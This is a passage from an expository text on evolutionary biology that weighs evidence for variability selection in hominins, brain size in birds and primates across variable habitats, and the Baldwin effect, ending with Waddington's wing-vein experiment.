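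The evidence that mammals search is partly neural, while the evidence here for crows and jays is behavioural, and stored associations or inherited caching rules could still explain much of it. A second, independent origin of planning in birds is therefore plausible but less certain than planning in mammals. Repeating the crow experiment but letting the crows see someone destroy the apparatus would be a better test of planning than another demonstration that a bird can wait overnight.

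## Did unstable climates make hominins flexible?

Humans are the only species that certainly plans, so researchers have often looked for the cause of planning in the conditions human ancestors faced. Hominins are humans and their extinct two-legged relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Until the mid-1990s, nearly every textbook explained hominins' main traits as adaptations to the African savanna. According to this explanation, apes that walked upright, made tools and had larger brains did better as dry grassland replaced forest.

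In *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), Richard Potts instead proposed variability selection, the hypothesis that growing environmental instability favoured hominin traits useful across many conditions. The savanna account requires a habitat that stayed much the same or became steadily drier, so that selection kept acting in the same direction. Potts argued that the direction kept reversing. Forest, grassland and lakes replaced one another over tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and a trait that suited one became a handicap in the next.

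He also distinguished his idea from adaptation to the seasons. A dry season comes every year, so each generation faces it and selection can adapt animals to it. The changes he had in mind were larger and too slow for any individual to live through a full cycle.

Part of his evidence is the ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the shells of tiny sea creatures, which reflects ocean temperature and the volume of ice on land. Over about the past six million years, the average ratio shifted by about 1.4 parts per thousand as the world cooled. During the past 700,000 years, single swings lasting about 100,000 years changed the ratio by 1.5 parts per thousand or more, which is larger than the entire long-term shift.

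When the climate changes, a species can keep living in similar conditions by moving with its preferred habitat. Potts therefore checked whether hominins stayed in places that changed around them. At Olorgesailie in southern Kenya, he counted 16 major changes to the landscape between 992,000 and 493,000 years ago, one every 31,000 years on average. Stone tools turn up in layers from times when the lake there was large, small or absent. Neanderthals used the French rock shelter of Combe Grenal through both warm woodland and cold steppe, and eventually switched from hunting mainly red deer to reindeer. However, they were slow to switch, and their bodies were specifically suited to cold.

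These sites show that hominins coped with a wide range of conditions, but an animal can do that without learning much. Potts's first example of versatility is a skeleton suited to both climbing and walking upright, which he suggests early hominins had because tree cover kept changing. He makes a stronger claim about the past 700,000 years, when brains grew quickly. In his view, instability then favoured brains that could represent very varied information and produce new responses, which is closer to planning.

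### How slow change could favour versatility

Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, describe how repeated changes in habitat can favor genes for versatility. In any one habitat, animals with these genes may leave fewer offspring than specialists, but the specialists lose their advantage each time the habitat changes. Over many changes, combinations of genes that work tolerably well everywhere can build up in the population. These genes spread only through the success of earlier generations in earlier changes, so the process involves no foresight.

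A made-up population shows both the appeal of this idea and its main difficulty. Wet and dry phases alternate. A wet specialist has a fitness of 1 in wet phases and 0.9 in dry ones, while a versatile animal has 0.97 in both. Over a full cycle the versatile type does better, since its geometric mean is 0.97 and the specialist's is about 0.95. Suppose the two types are equally common when a wet phase begins. If each phase lasts 20 generations, the number of versatile animals per specialist falls to

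$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

by the end of the wet phase. It then rises to about 2.4 by the end of the dry phase, and it grows by the same factor in every later cycle.

If each phase lasts 500 generations, or 10,000 years for a species with 20-year generations, the ratio at the end of the first wet phase is

$$0.97^{500} \approx 0.00000024$$

which is one versatile animal for every four million specialists. In a smaller population the versatile type would almost certainly have died out before the climate turned. Its better long-run average is useless if no animal survives to benefit from it.

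If versatility lowered fitness by only 0.1% in wet phases, however, the ratio would still be about 0.61 after 500 generations. Mutation could also produce the versatile type again, or versatile animals could return from a neighbouring region where conditions differed. But mutation and migration can bring back dry specialists too, and in a long dry phase these would outcompete the versatile animals. Slow cycles most plausibly favour versatility when it lowers fitness only slightly, or when each change of habitat is so severe that specialists can't recover in time.

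In 2011, the archaeologist Matt Grove published computational models that examined whether variability selection is feasible. Potts and Faith cite them as tests of the idea, but wrote in 2015 that its feasibility still needed mathematical and experimental work. They also cite an experiment in which bacteria with lower competitive fitness eventually won because they had more potential to adapt further. This supports the claim that selection can favour a type that is currently losing, but the bacteria had a greater capacity to evolve, which is different from an individual animal's ability to change its behaviour.

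### Eight long unstable stages

If instability produced versatility, the important events in hominin evolution should fall in unstable periods. Potts and Faith dated those periods from the Earth's orbit. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis alternately strengthens and weakens the African monsoon, producing a wet-dry cycle of roughly 20,000 years. The strength of this cycle depends on the shape of the orbit, which varies in cycles of about 100,000 and 413,000 years. When the orbit is close to a circle, wet and dry phases differ less.

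Potts and Faith classed a period as stable if the eccentricity of Earth's orbit, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, was at or below 0.0144, one standard deviation below the average for the past five million years. This left 32 unstable stages, lasting between 19,000 and 328,000 years. Potts and Faith concentrated on the eight longest, which each lasted more than 192,000 years.

Two sea-floor records served as a check on the orbital model. The variability of dust blown into the Arabian Sea rose or fell as the model predicted at 53 of 60 boundaries between stages. Dark layers in the eastern Mediterranean, which form when the Nile floods strongly, matched the predictions at only 37 of 59 boundaries, and about half would match by chance.

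Potts and Faith then counted how many events in hominin evolution overlapped the eight long stages, which cover 42.7% of the past five million years. They shuffled the dates of the events 5,000 times to see how many would overlap by chance.

| Event | Overlapping with a long unstable stage | Probability of at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance of a hominin species in East Africa | 8 of 9 | 0.024 |
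| Last appearance of a hominin species there | 4 of 7 | 0.692 |
| New kind of stone tool or spread out of Africa | 6 of 7 | 0.041 |

The orbital calculation is a strength because it sets the boundaries of the stages without reference to fossils. Better preservation in unstable stages also doesn't seem to explain the result. At Hadar in Ethiopia, the long unstable stage has yielded about 10 specimens of *Australopithecus afarensis* per 100,000 years, compared with about 41 in the rest of the sequence.

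However, the statistics are fragile. If a new discovery moved one of the eight first appearances out of a long stage, the probability would rise from 0.024 to about 0.1, on a rough calculation that gives each event an even chance of overlapping with a long stage. The events are also not fully independent. Early *Homo*, the heavy-jawed hominin *Paranthropus* and one of the first stone-tool traditions all appear in the stage between 2.8 and 2.47 million years ago, so one favourable period could account for all three.

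The spread of *Homo* into Asia is more direct evidence of flexibility than new species and new tools. Toolmakers had reached the Nihewan Basin in northern China by 1.66 million years ago. Over the period of their visits, pollen from the site ranged from about 60% grassland and dry-country plants to almost 100% woodland plants. At around the same time, *Homo* was living in tropical Java. Potts and Faith conclude that these hominins did not simply follow an expanding grassland. Their success in such different places does not show what made them versatile.

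### Lakes that came and went

Mark Maslin, Martin Trauth and colleagues developed a related account, often called the pulsed climate hypothesis. In some basins of East Africa's Rift Valley, a modest change in rainfall can create a deep lake or dry it out. They proposed that hominin evolution was concentrated in three periods when large lakes repeatedly formed and disappeared, about 2.7 to 2.5, 1.9 to 1.7 and 1.1 to 0.9 million years ago.

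Sediments in Kenya's Tugen Hills record one of these periods. Potts and Faith describe five thick layers of diatomite, a rock made from the remains of lake algae, alternating with sediments laid down on land. The layers formed between 2.7 and 2.55 million years ago. The ages of the lake layers match peaks in the solar heating that drives the monsoon, so the lakes followed the orbital cycle. Hominins lived in the area at the time.

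The brain-size evidence is mixed. In 2013, Susanne Shultz and Maslin reported that the largest increase in hominin brain size, about 1.9 million years ago, came when deep lakes appeared along the length of the Rift Valley. But later increases came in dry periods with few or no lakes, so even if lakes caused the largest increase, something else must have caused the later ones.

*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports an analysis of 233 hominin specimens that raises a similar problem for Potts and Faith's stages. Brain size showed no sustained change between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, then increased over the long term, with a plateau along the way. Three of the eight long unstable stages fall in the earlier interval. Brains could have become more flexible without growing, but then increases in brain size can't count as evidence for the hypothesis.

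### The cores near Olorgesailie

Olorgesailie gives the most detailed picture of a single change in behaviour. For hundreds of thousands of years, hominins there made tools in the Acheulean tradition, which is known for large hand axes. By about 300,000 years ago they had replaced them with the smaller and more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. Erosion has left gaps in the layers that contain the tools, so researchers drilled about 24 km away to get a more complete environmental record.

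Potts, Dommain and colleagues found that the area's resources were fairly stable until about 400,000 years ago, when supplies of fresh water, grassland and tree cover began to fluctuate more and more (*Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, 2020). Ben‐Dor and Barkai date the sharp rise in variability to between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago. Many of the large plant-eating mammals disappeared or gave way to different species around this time.

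Unlike a global climate curve, the cores record water and vegetation close to where the hominins lived. But they don't establish whether the climate or the tools changed first, because the instability began 400,000 years ago and the new tools replaced the old ones at some point between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago.

Climate was also only one cause of the disruption. Potts and colleagues attribute it to movements of the Earth's crust combined with changes in water and vegetation. This may explain why the disruption started about 40,000 years before the long unstable stage that the orbital model places between 358,000 and 50,000 years ago.

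An earlier period at the same place shows that instability alone was not enough to produce the Middle Stone Age. Of 30 major landscape changes that Potts and a colleague identified in roughly 700,000 years of sediment, 21 occurred between 1.1 and 0.9 million years ago, yet hominins went on making Acheulean tools throughout. Perhaps they were already flexible enough to manage with the same tools, or perhaps a later population had abilities that they lacked.

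### Does species turnover measure flexibility?

Unstable climates also affected other African mammals, which left far more fossils than hominins did. In 2022, Andrew Cohen and colleagues compared environmental variability across the continent with the rates at which species of large mammals, mostly antelopes and their relatives, appeared and died out. Stolte (2022) describes the work for the University of Arizona in *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*.

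The team combined 17 records from lakes, oceans and exposed rock, including pollen, dust and leaf waxes. They measured how much each record varied within blocks of 20,000, 100,000 and 400,000 years, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. To allow for gaps in the fossil record, they borrowed a method wildlife biologists use to estimate animal populations. If a species' fossils appear in the first, second and fourth periods but not the third, it must still have existed in the third, and the team can use such gaps to estimate how incomplete the record is.

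Variability rose over the past 3.5 million years, but the team found no significant correlation between it and the rate at which species appeared or died out. Cohen said the data were "very inconsistent" with the importance many researchers give to variability. He and his colleagues acknowledge that variability selection could still be correct but work at a different scale.

Turnover is a poor measure of flexibility. A flexible species should survive changes that kill specialists, so the spread of flexibility could reduce turnover instead of raising it. A lineage can also change a lot without splitting into new species. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite an estimate that 64% to 88% of the increase in hominin brain size happened within lineages. Potts wrote in 1998 that adaptive change might be only loosely connected to the formation of species.

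But Potts and Faith later used the first appearances of species as evidence for their hypothesis. If turnover is a poor measure of flexibility, their most significant statistical result is weaker support than it seemed. Otherwise, the lack of a correlation in other mammals is a serious problem. They could argue that hominins responded differently from antelopes, but they would need to explain why, since both lived through the same changes.

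### Larger brains where rainfall was steadier

Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, tested the connection with brains more directly. They collected 166 estimates of brain size from *Homo* fossils of the past million years and used a climate model to reconstruct conditions at each site and date. The fossils came from *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and a mixed group of earlier hominins that the researchers call Mid-Pleistocene *Homo*.

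For each fossil, Will and colleagues had five measures of average conditions, such as temperature, rainfall and plant growth, and five measures of how much these varied over 10,000 years. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times to allow for uncertain dates and to keep sites with many fossils from dominating. Two of the ten measures predicted brain size:

- **Variation in rainfall.** Brains were smaller where rainfall varied more over 10,000 years, by 2.7% for each unit on a logarithmic scale. For a brain of 1,400 cm³, this is about 38 cm³. Including rainfall variation improved the prediction in 78% of the repeats.
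- **Plant growth.** Brains were larger where plants grew less, but only in Mid-Pleistocene *Homo*. Will and colleagues suggest that open, less productive landscapes had more large grazing animals, and that hunting them went with changes in cognition.

Temperature predicted body size but not brain size.

The rainfall result is the opposite of what variability selection would predict. Will and colleagues propose that lineages with large brains were more likely to die out where food was unreliable over thousands of years. This fits the earlier evidence that a brain needs a constant supply of energy. An unstable environment could make flexibility more useful while making the brain that provides it harder to feed.

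The result is too weak to refute Potts. Rainfall variation explained only about 5% of the differences in brain size, compared with 47% for the group a fossil belonged to. Simulations showed that the study had little power to detect effects of long-term variability, and studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect and occasionally get their direction wrong. The fossils also cover only the last million years, but much of Potts's argument concerns earlier hominins.

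Ben-Dor and Barkai object to the logic of the hypothesis. A wider range of conditions should favour broader tolerance, but it does not obviously favour change that continues in one direction for two million years, as the growth of hominin brains roughly did. Stable and unstable stages also alternate, while brain size, tools and the distances people travelled do not rise and fall with them, so something must have preserved the gains through the stable stages. Ben-Dor and Barkai think Potts tacitly relies on culture to do this. Genes could also have preserved some of the gains, if versatility had become universal and selection had few specialists left to favour.

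Another reason they judge the hypothesis's time course incomplete is that its unstable stages end before the major cultural changes of the last 50,000 years. This criticism is only partly fair, because Potts and Faith's most recent long stage lasted until about 50,000 years ago and includes the first appearance of *Homo sapiens* and the beginnings of the Later Stone Age, although farming came much later.

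Two of Ben‐Dor and Barkai's other criticisms are more damaging. Variability selection does not explain where the energy for a larger brain came from, and many African mammals experienced the same instability without becoming anything like humans. Potts points to traits that hominins already had, such as upright walking and a varied diet, which would make instability one condition among several. Ben‐Dor and Barkai favour a rival explanation, that human ancestors adapted as hunting reduced the size of their prey over time, but they grant that climate researchers can measure variability without relying on hominin fossils.

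### Too slow for learning

The cycles in Potts's hypothesis are very long compared with a lifetime. If a generation is 20 years, a wet-dry cycle of 20,000 years lasts 1,000 generations, and the landscape changes he describes were typically 500 to 5,000 generations apart. When change is this slow, what an animal learns stays reliable for its lifetime, but selection also has time to adjust instinct, so the theory of learning gives little reason to expect learners to do better than animals that rely on instinct.

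Slow change can still favour versatile bodies, broad diets or brains that cope with many conditions, provided the versatile type survives the long phases in which specialists do better. This process differs from the one that favoured learning in Mery and Kawecki's fly experiment, where the right fruit changed every generation.

Ice cores from Greenland show swings between warmth and severe cold within a century or even a decade, and some researchers have suggested that such events made hominins adaptable. Potts doubted this because cores from Antarctica lack the same abrupt swings and the changes at hominin sites did not appear to be both rapid and extreme. But a lake in a shallow basin might disappear within a few generations even if the climate changed slowly.

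The long cycles could also have changed how predictable ordinary years were. Potts and Faith point out that the orbital cycle altered the length, strength and timing of the rainy seasons. If unstable stages also brought runs of good and bad decades, a child might grow up with different food sources from its parents but be able to rely on them for much of its life. Learning should be most useful under those conditions. Selection for learning would then come from the short-term variation that Potts considered too small to explain human flexibility, and the orbital stages would matter only because they increased that variation.

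None of the tests so far can show whether this happened. The shortest blocks in Cohen's study span 1,000 generations, and Will and colleagues' climate data come in steps of 1,000 years, or 50 generations. Evidence about planning would require data on even shorter periods, because habits are enough for an animal whose food sources stay the same for decades. Lake sediments with yearly layers could at least show how long a good or bad spell lasted, and so whether what a young hominin learned about finding food was still true when it had young of its own.

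## Do animals in variable environments have larger brains?

The hominin record follows a single lineage and its close relatives, so brains and climates could have changed together by coincidence. But biologists can also compare hundreds of living species to test whether those in more variable places have larger brains. These comparisons measure the brain, which planning requires, but most don't test for planning.

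### Making species comparable

Big animals have big brains largely because they are big, so researchers first work out the brain expected for an animal's size. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, fitted this line to 2,062 bird species:

$$\ln(\text{brain}) = -2.48 + 0.59\,\ln(\text{body})$$

A 500 g bird should have a brain of about 3.3 g. If its brain weighs 8 g, its relative brain size is $\ln(8/3.3)$, or about 0.9. If its brain weighs 2.5 g, its relative brain size is about −0.3.

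Shared ancestry is a harder problem. Suppose ten species of crow live in the far north and all have large brains. They may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case they record one evolutionary event instead of ten. Researchers allow for this by assuming that the unexplained parts of two species' brain sizes are correlated to the extent that the species share a history:

$$\rho_{ij} = \lambda\,\frac{t_{ij}}{T}$$

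Here $t_{ij}$ is how long the two lineages shared their ancestry before splitting, $T$ is the age of the family tree, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from the data. In the bird studies, $\lambda$ is about 0.9. If the tree is 100 million years old and the ten crow species all split from one another 10 million years ago, each pair has a correlation of 0.81. The ten species then give about as much information about the group's average as 1.2 independent species would.

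Correcting for relatedness can remove an apparent pattern. In *Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates*, Allen and Kay found that related New World monkeys strongly resemble each other in diet, brain size and body size. Once they corrected for this, diet quality no longer correlated significantly with brain size. But the correction can't show which of two traits came first, or whether a third caused both.

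### Two opposing predictions

The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals from environmental change. When one food runs out, a flexible animal can switch to another or search somewhere else. If this is right, brains should be larger where conditions vary. The energy argument implies the opposite, because a large brain needs constant fuel and is a liability where food regularly runs short.

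Both effects can act on the same species. A larger brain is an advantage in a lean season if it helps the animal find more food than it takes to fuel the brain, so the result should depend on whether there is any food to find. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) compared 30 species and found smaller brains where the seasons differed more. Hibernation, the subject of *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions*, may be part of the reason, because a hibernating frog has to fuel its brain all winter but can't use it to find food.

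### Birds in new and changeable places

By moving hundreds of bird species around the world, people have created an unplanned experiment. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed 645 introductions of 195 species. Species with larger brains for their body size established themselves more often, even after the researchers accounted for the effort put into each introduction. *Smart Moves* reports the same pattern for introduced amphibians and reptiles in six of seven biogeographic regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because scarce resources there made a large brain harder to sustain.

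Birds with larger brains also survive better in their usual surroundings, according to *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, which draws on adult death rates from more than 300 wild populations of 220 species. In *Slowly but Surely*, Song and van Schaik found that larger brains improve the survival of the young across 18 primate species.

These studies show that a large brain can be useful, but they don't measure how variable the animals' surroundings were. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured this for birds in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*. They filled 4,744 museum skulls from 1,217 species with lead shot to measure the volume of the brain cavity. They then used 15 years of satellite images to measure how much the greenness of the vegetation, a rough guide to the amount of food, varied within and between years across each species' range.

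Among 835 species that stay in the same region all year, brains were larger where greenness varied more within the year, where snow lay longer, and where years differed more from one another. Sayol and colleagues combined these measures into two independent scales. Brains were about 4% larger for each standard deviation increase on the main scale, and about 2% larger for each standard deviation increase on the second. For the 500 g bird, 4% is just over a tenth of a gram.

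The result held after controlling for diet, habitat, development time and three aspects of social life. However, the two scales together explained only about 4% of the variation in brain size after accounting for body size. The share was much higher in some groups, reaching 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% in owls, though the owl sample had only 21 species. In migratory birds, which leave before the lean season, brain size did not vary with environmental variability.

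Differences between years explained 4% of the variation in brain size, and differences within a year explained 2%. This fits the theory of learning slightly better than it fits a simple effect of harsh winters, because winter comes every year and selection can prepare birds for it. But places with severe winters also tend to have unpredictable years, and greenness measures how much conditions change, not how useful a bird's own experience is for deciding what to do next.

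### Did the brains or the habitats come first?

The cognitive buffer hypothesis is about why large brains evolved, so the order of events matters. Lineages might have moved into variable habitats and then evolved larger brains, or they might have evolved large brains elsewhere for some other reason and then been able to survive in variable habitats where others died out.

Sayol and colleagues reconstructed the history of brain size along the family tree of birds. In the best-fitting model, selection pulled brain size towards a different optimum in each type of region, with larger optima for residents of temperate regions than for residents of the tropics. They acknowledge that this does not settle whether birds evolved larger brains before or after they began living in temperate regions.

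Fristoe and colleagues addressed the order more directly. They first tested whether large brains protect birds from variable conditions, using yearly counts of 126 North American species. In species with small brains for their body size, numbers fluctuated more from year to year where the climate was more variable and less predictable. Large-brained species had fairly stable numbers in all climates. The analysis could not fully allow for crowding, which also makes populations rise and fall. A check that did allow for it covered only 27 species, and its result was significant in 41% of the 1,000 possible family trees the researchers tried.

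They then classified 1,288 resident species from around the world as having a small or large brain and a stable or variable habitat, and estimated how readily lineages had moved between the four resulting states.

| Evolutionary change | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small brain to large brain | Variable habitats and stable ones | No sign that it was more likely in variable habitats |
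| Stable habitat to variable habitat | Large-brained lineages and small-brained ones | More likely in large-brained lineages |
| Variable habitat to stable habitat | Large-brained lineages and small-brained ones | No difference |

The cutoffs between "small" and "large" and between "stable" and "variable" are arbitrary, so Fristoe and colleagues tried several. The first result held for every combination, and one combination gave weak evidence that large brains evolved more readily in stable habitats. The second result held unless the cutoffs were very strict. Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills evolved some of the largest relative brain sizes among birds, with no sign that their ancestors lived in especially variable places.

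This is a serious problem for the cognitive buffer hypothesis as an account of how large brains originated, though the evidence has limits. The ancestors' habitats are inferred from where living species are found today, and climate may be the wrong kind of variability to measure. Fristoe and colleagues note that parrots and hornbills in steady climates still have to cope with fruit that ripens at different times and places. But they warn that if "variability" covers every difficulty a clever animal can solve, the hypothesis would no longer distinguish between very different kinds of selection.

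Sayol and colleagues point out that even if large brains came first, something must have kept them from shrinking, since they use so much energy. Variable conditions may therefore preserve large brains more often than they produce them. Islands could be an exception. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behaviour on islands, cites a comparison of over 1,900 bird species in which island birds had larger brains, a difference linked to unpredictable conditions from year to year. It also cites a study of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict which ones colonized islands. Together, these results suggest that larger brains evolved after the birds reached the islands.

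### Two ways to survive a winter

Grouse live all year in some of the most variable climates on Earth, and they have some of the smallest brains of any birds relative to body size. Sayol and colleagues had noticed that the group containing grouse and pheasants did not fit the general pattern they found. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether such birds were statistical noise.

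One study grouped 1,280 resident bird species by climate and compared the birds in each region with 10,000 random samples drawn from all the species. In most regions, relative brain size followed a bell-shaped distribution. In the regions with the coldest and least predictable winters, very large and very small brains were both more common than expected by chance, and medium ones were almost absent. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions did not show this split, which suggests that winter conditions cause it.

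The small-brained residents eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are poor food but available all year. Digesting them takes a large gut, which uses a lot of energy. These birds also have large bodies, which retain heat and store fat well, and they produce many young, so their numbers can recover after a bad winter. The large-brained residents eat richer food and raise fewer young.

Both predictions therefore seem to hold for some of the birds. A harsh, variable climate selects against medium-sized brains, and a lineage's existing diet may determine whether it evolves a large brain or a small one. Averaging across all species hides these opposite trends, which is one reason the overall effect of variation is so small.

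### Seasons and primates

*Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* used satellite and climate data to compare the ranges of living primates. It found no correlation between relative brain size and how seasonal the habitat was, either across primates as a whole or within any major group.

Van Woerden and colleagues explained part of the difficulty by measuring what the animals ate. In 2010 they had found that lemurs and their relatives have smaller brains in more seasonal habitats, as the energy argument predicts. In a later study of Old World monkeys and apes, they separated the seasonality of the habitat from the seasonality of the animal's energy intake. To take invented numbers, if the food in a forest varies by 40% over the year but one species' intake varies by only 15%, that species' behaviour has evened out its diet by 25 percentage points. Species with larger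 brains evened out their diets more, and species whose intake still fluctuated a lot had smaller brains.

On this evidence, seasonal habitats can favour larger brains, but only in lineages that can use a larger brain to find food in the bad months. Correlating brain size with habitat alone combines these lineages with the others, so the two effects may cancel out.

Comparisons within one species avoid some of these problems, because the animals have much the same brain and body. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* (Kalan, Kulik and colleagues, 2020) recorded which of 31 behaviours were present in each of 144 wild chimpanzee communities. The behaviours include cracking nuts, fishing for algae and resting in caves, and more than half are probably cultural. The study tested three measures of variability: how much rainfall changes over the year, whether the community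 lives in savannah woodland or forest, and how far it is from the places where forest survived the dry periods of the ice ages.

All three were associated with more behaviours, but only distance from the old forests had a clear effect, with a 99% probability of being positive. The probability was 89% for rainfall and 85% for savannah, and both estimates were compatible with no effect. When Kalan and colleagues grouped the behaviours into 13 broader categories, the effect of distance became uncertain too.

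The study also measures how many behaviours a community has, rather than how flexible each animal is. Chimpanzees in hot savannah may use caves and bathe simply because it is hot, and a young chimpanzee can learn nut-cracking by watching others and practising. Chimpanzees in a community with more behaviours may therefore be no better at solving new problems. Communities that researchers had watched for longer also had more recorded behaviours. Kalan and colleagues controlled for this, but researchers may still have missed some behaviours.

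### Company and fruit

Besides variable conditions, there are two other main explanations for large brains. According to *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, biologists traditionally contrast social intelligence hypotheses, based on the demands of living with others, with ecological hypotheses, based on those of finding food. The best-known social version is Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. A monkey in a large group has to keep track of its allies, its rivals and their relationships with one another, and the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the group, from 10 pairs among five animals to 1,225 among 50.

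Alex DeCasien and colleagues challenged this in their 2017 study, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, an account of the work, gives two possible reasons. Fruit grows in scattered places at particular times and often has a protective skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought. It is also richer food, which helps to fuel a larger brain. Comparing the brain sizes of fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters can't distinguish between these explanations.

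Later analyses have found more support for the social explanation, but not enough to make it the leading one again. *Why big brains?* compared primates and carnivores. In primates, diet appeared in every one of its best models, and whole-brain size was also linked to two measures of social life. In carnivores, the data supported an ecological explanation. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that primates' brains grew as they came to rely on large groups for protection from predators, but that substantial growth was possible only in species that ate more fruit. On this account, group living would explain why larger brains were useful, and diet would explain how primates could sustain them.

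Outside primates, the social explanation has a mixed record. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports it with a comparison within one species, but covers only two populations, so another difference between their habitats could explain the result. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) studied octopuses, squid and cuttlefish because most of them live alone and die young. They registered their predictions in advance. Across 79 species, larger brains went with shallow water and life on the seafloor, while measures of social life made no difference. Their theory is that a large brain is worth having where food is plentiful but hard to get, which again combines a benefit with a supply of energy. They did not test whether conditions varied.

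When several causes occur together, correlations cannot show how much each contributed. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead modeled mathematically how an individual should divide its energy between brain, body and reproduction over its life. In the model, the individual needs skills to get energy, and a larger brain holds more skills but uses more energy. They varied the mixture of challenges the individual faced and looked for one that produced a brain and body of human size. The mixture that fit best was 60% ecological challenges (such as finding and preparing food alone), 30% cooperative challenges (in which people face nature together) and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed almost nothing.

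These shares are the best-fitting mixture within the model. They apply only to the human lineage and would change if the model's assumptions about skills and energy were wrong. The model was built to explain brain size, so it does not show whether the skills were habits, plans or knowledge learned from others.

### What brain size leaves out

Most of the comparisons above use relative brain size, which may not be the right measure. A 100 kg bird with a 40 g brain has five times as much brain as the 500 g bird with an 8 g brain. But by the equation for birds, the larger bird should have a brain of about 75 g, so its relative brain size is only −0.6, compared with 0.9 for the smaller bird.

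Direct tests of cognition could show whether absolute or relative brain size matters more. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species of mammals and birds two tests of self-control. In one, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching for the food it could see. Absolute brain size predicted the scores. Relative brain size had no strong link with them, as Basava and colleagues recount, and social group size had none.

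The large studies of variable habitats measured relative brain size, which is the wrong measure if absolute size is what counts. Some evidence supports using relative size, however. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a recent review, describes a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem, though it also calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability highly controversial. Sayol and colleagues argue that relative size is the better guide to learning in birds. The right measure may depend on the group of animals and the task.

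A brain's neuron count is a better guide to its abilities than its size is. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, which helps to explain how a crow can compete with an ape on some tests. Neuron counts are also a better guide to energy use, because Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) point out in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* that the energy a brain uses rises in proportion to its number of neurons. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, so even a total count is a poor guide to how many are available for any one ability.

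None of these measures distinguishes planning from habit, because extra neurons could just as well improve a bird's memory or its learning from reward. *Food quality influences behavioural flexibility and cognition in wild house mice* notes that flexible behaviour need not involve demanding cognition. The cylinder test doesn't isolate planning either, since an animal can pass it by sticking to a trained habit. Planning also may not require a large brain, since the jumping spiders that chose the right detour have brains smaller than a pinhead.

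A more informative study would compare how animals from stable and variable habitats do on a test like the emptied cup, in which habit and planning lead to different choices. The best subjects would be related species with similar brain sizes but different habitats, because brain size could not explain any difference in their choices.

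## Does learned behaviour become instinct when conditions settle?

If variable conditions preserve large brains in birds, a long stable period might lead to smaller ones. The inequality for learning implies that selection favours instinct once the inherited response is nearly always right. But it compares the two strategies only after both have evolved, and doesn't describe how selection gets from learning to instinct or whether learning speeds up or slows down the change.

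### Baldwin and Waddington

Ostriches develop calluses on their rumps before they hatch. Calluses normally form where something rubs the skin, but nothing has yet rubbed the embryo. Followers of the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck could explain such cases by arguing that parents pass on what their bodies acquire during life. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed an explanation that didn't require this kind of inheritance.

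*No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) recounts Baldwin's argument that when conditions change, the animals that can adapt within their own lifetimes survive and breed. Their survival keeps the lineage going while inherited variations in the same direction accumulate, until the young develop the trait without having to acquire it. Baldwin gave intelligence a large part in this process, according to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023).

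The term "Baldwin effect" now means any influence that learning within a lifetime has on the direction or speed of genetic evolution. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* calls the name misleading, because two other scientists published the idea in the same year as Baldwin and because the name covers several effects.

The biologist Conrad Waddington gave the name genetic assimilation to a narrower process, in which a response that at first needs an environmental trigger comes to develop without it. Waddington thought development is normally buffered, so animals with somewhat different genes still grow up alike. Unusual conditions can overcome the buffering and expose the differences, and selection can then favour the animals that respond most strongly.

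In Baldwin's account, learning gives a lineage time to evolve. Waddington argued that unusual conditions also reveal the genetic variation that selection uses. He therefore objected to a 1950s version of Baldwin's idea in which a lucky mutation eventually produces the trait that animals had been acquiring, because he thought this left no real connection between the acquired trait and the inherited one.

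### Flies with broken wing veins

In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) tested his idea on fruit flies from a wild Edinburgh strain. He heated the pupae to 40°C for four hours, and about a third of the flies emerged with a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing. This defect never appeared in untreated flies of this strain. He bred one line only from affected flies and another only from normal ones, and repeated the heat treatment in every generation.

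| Generation | Affected after heating, line bred from affected flies | Affected after heating, line bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 8 | 74% | 33% |
| 12 | 74% | 14% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |

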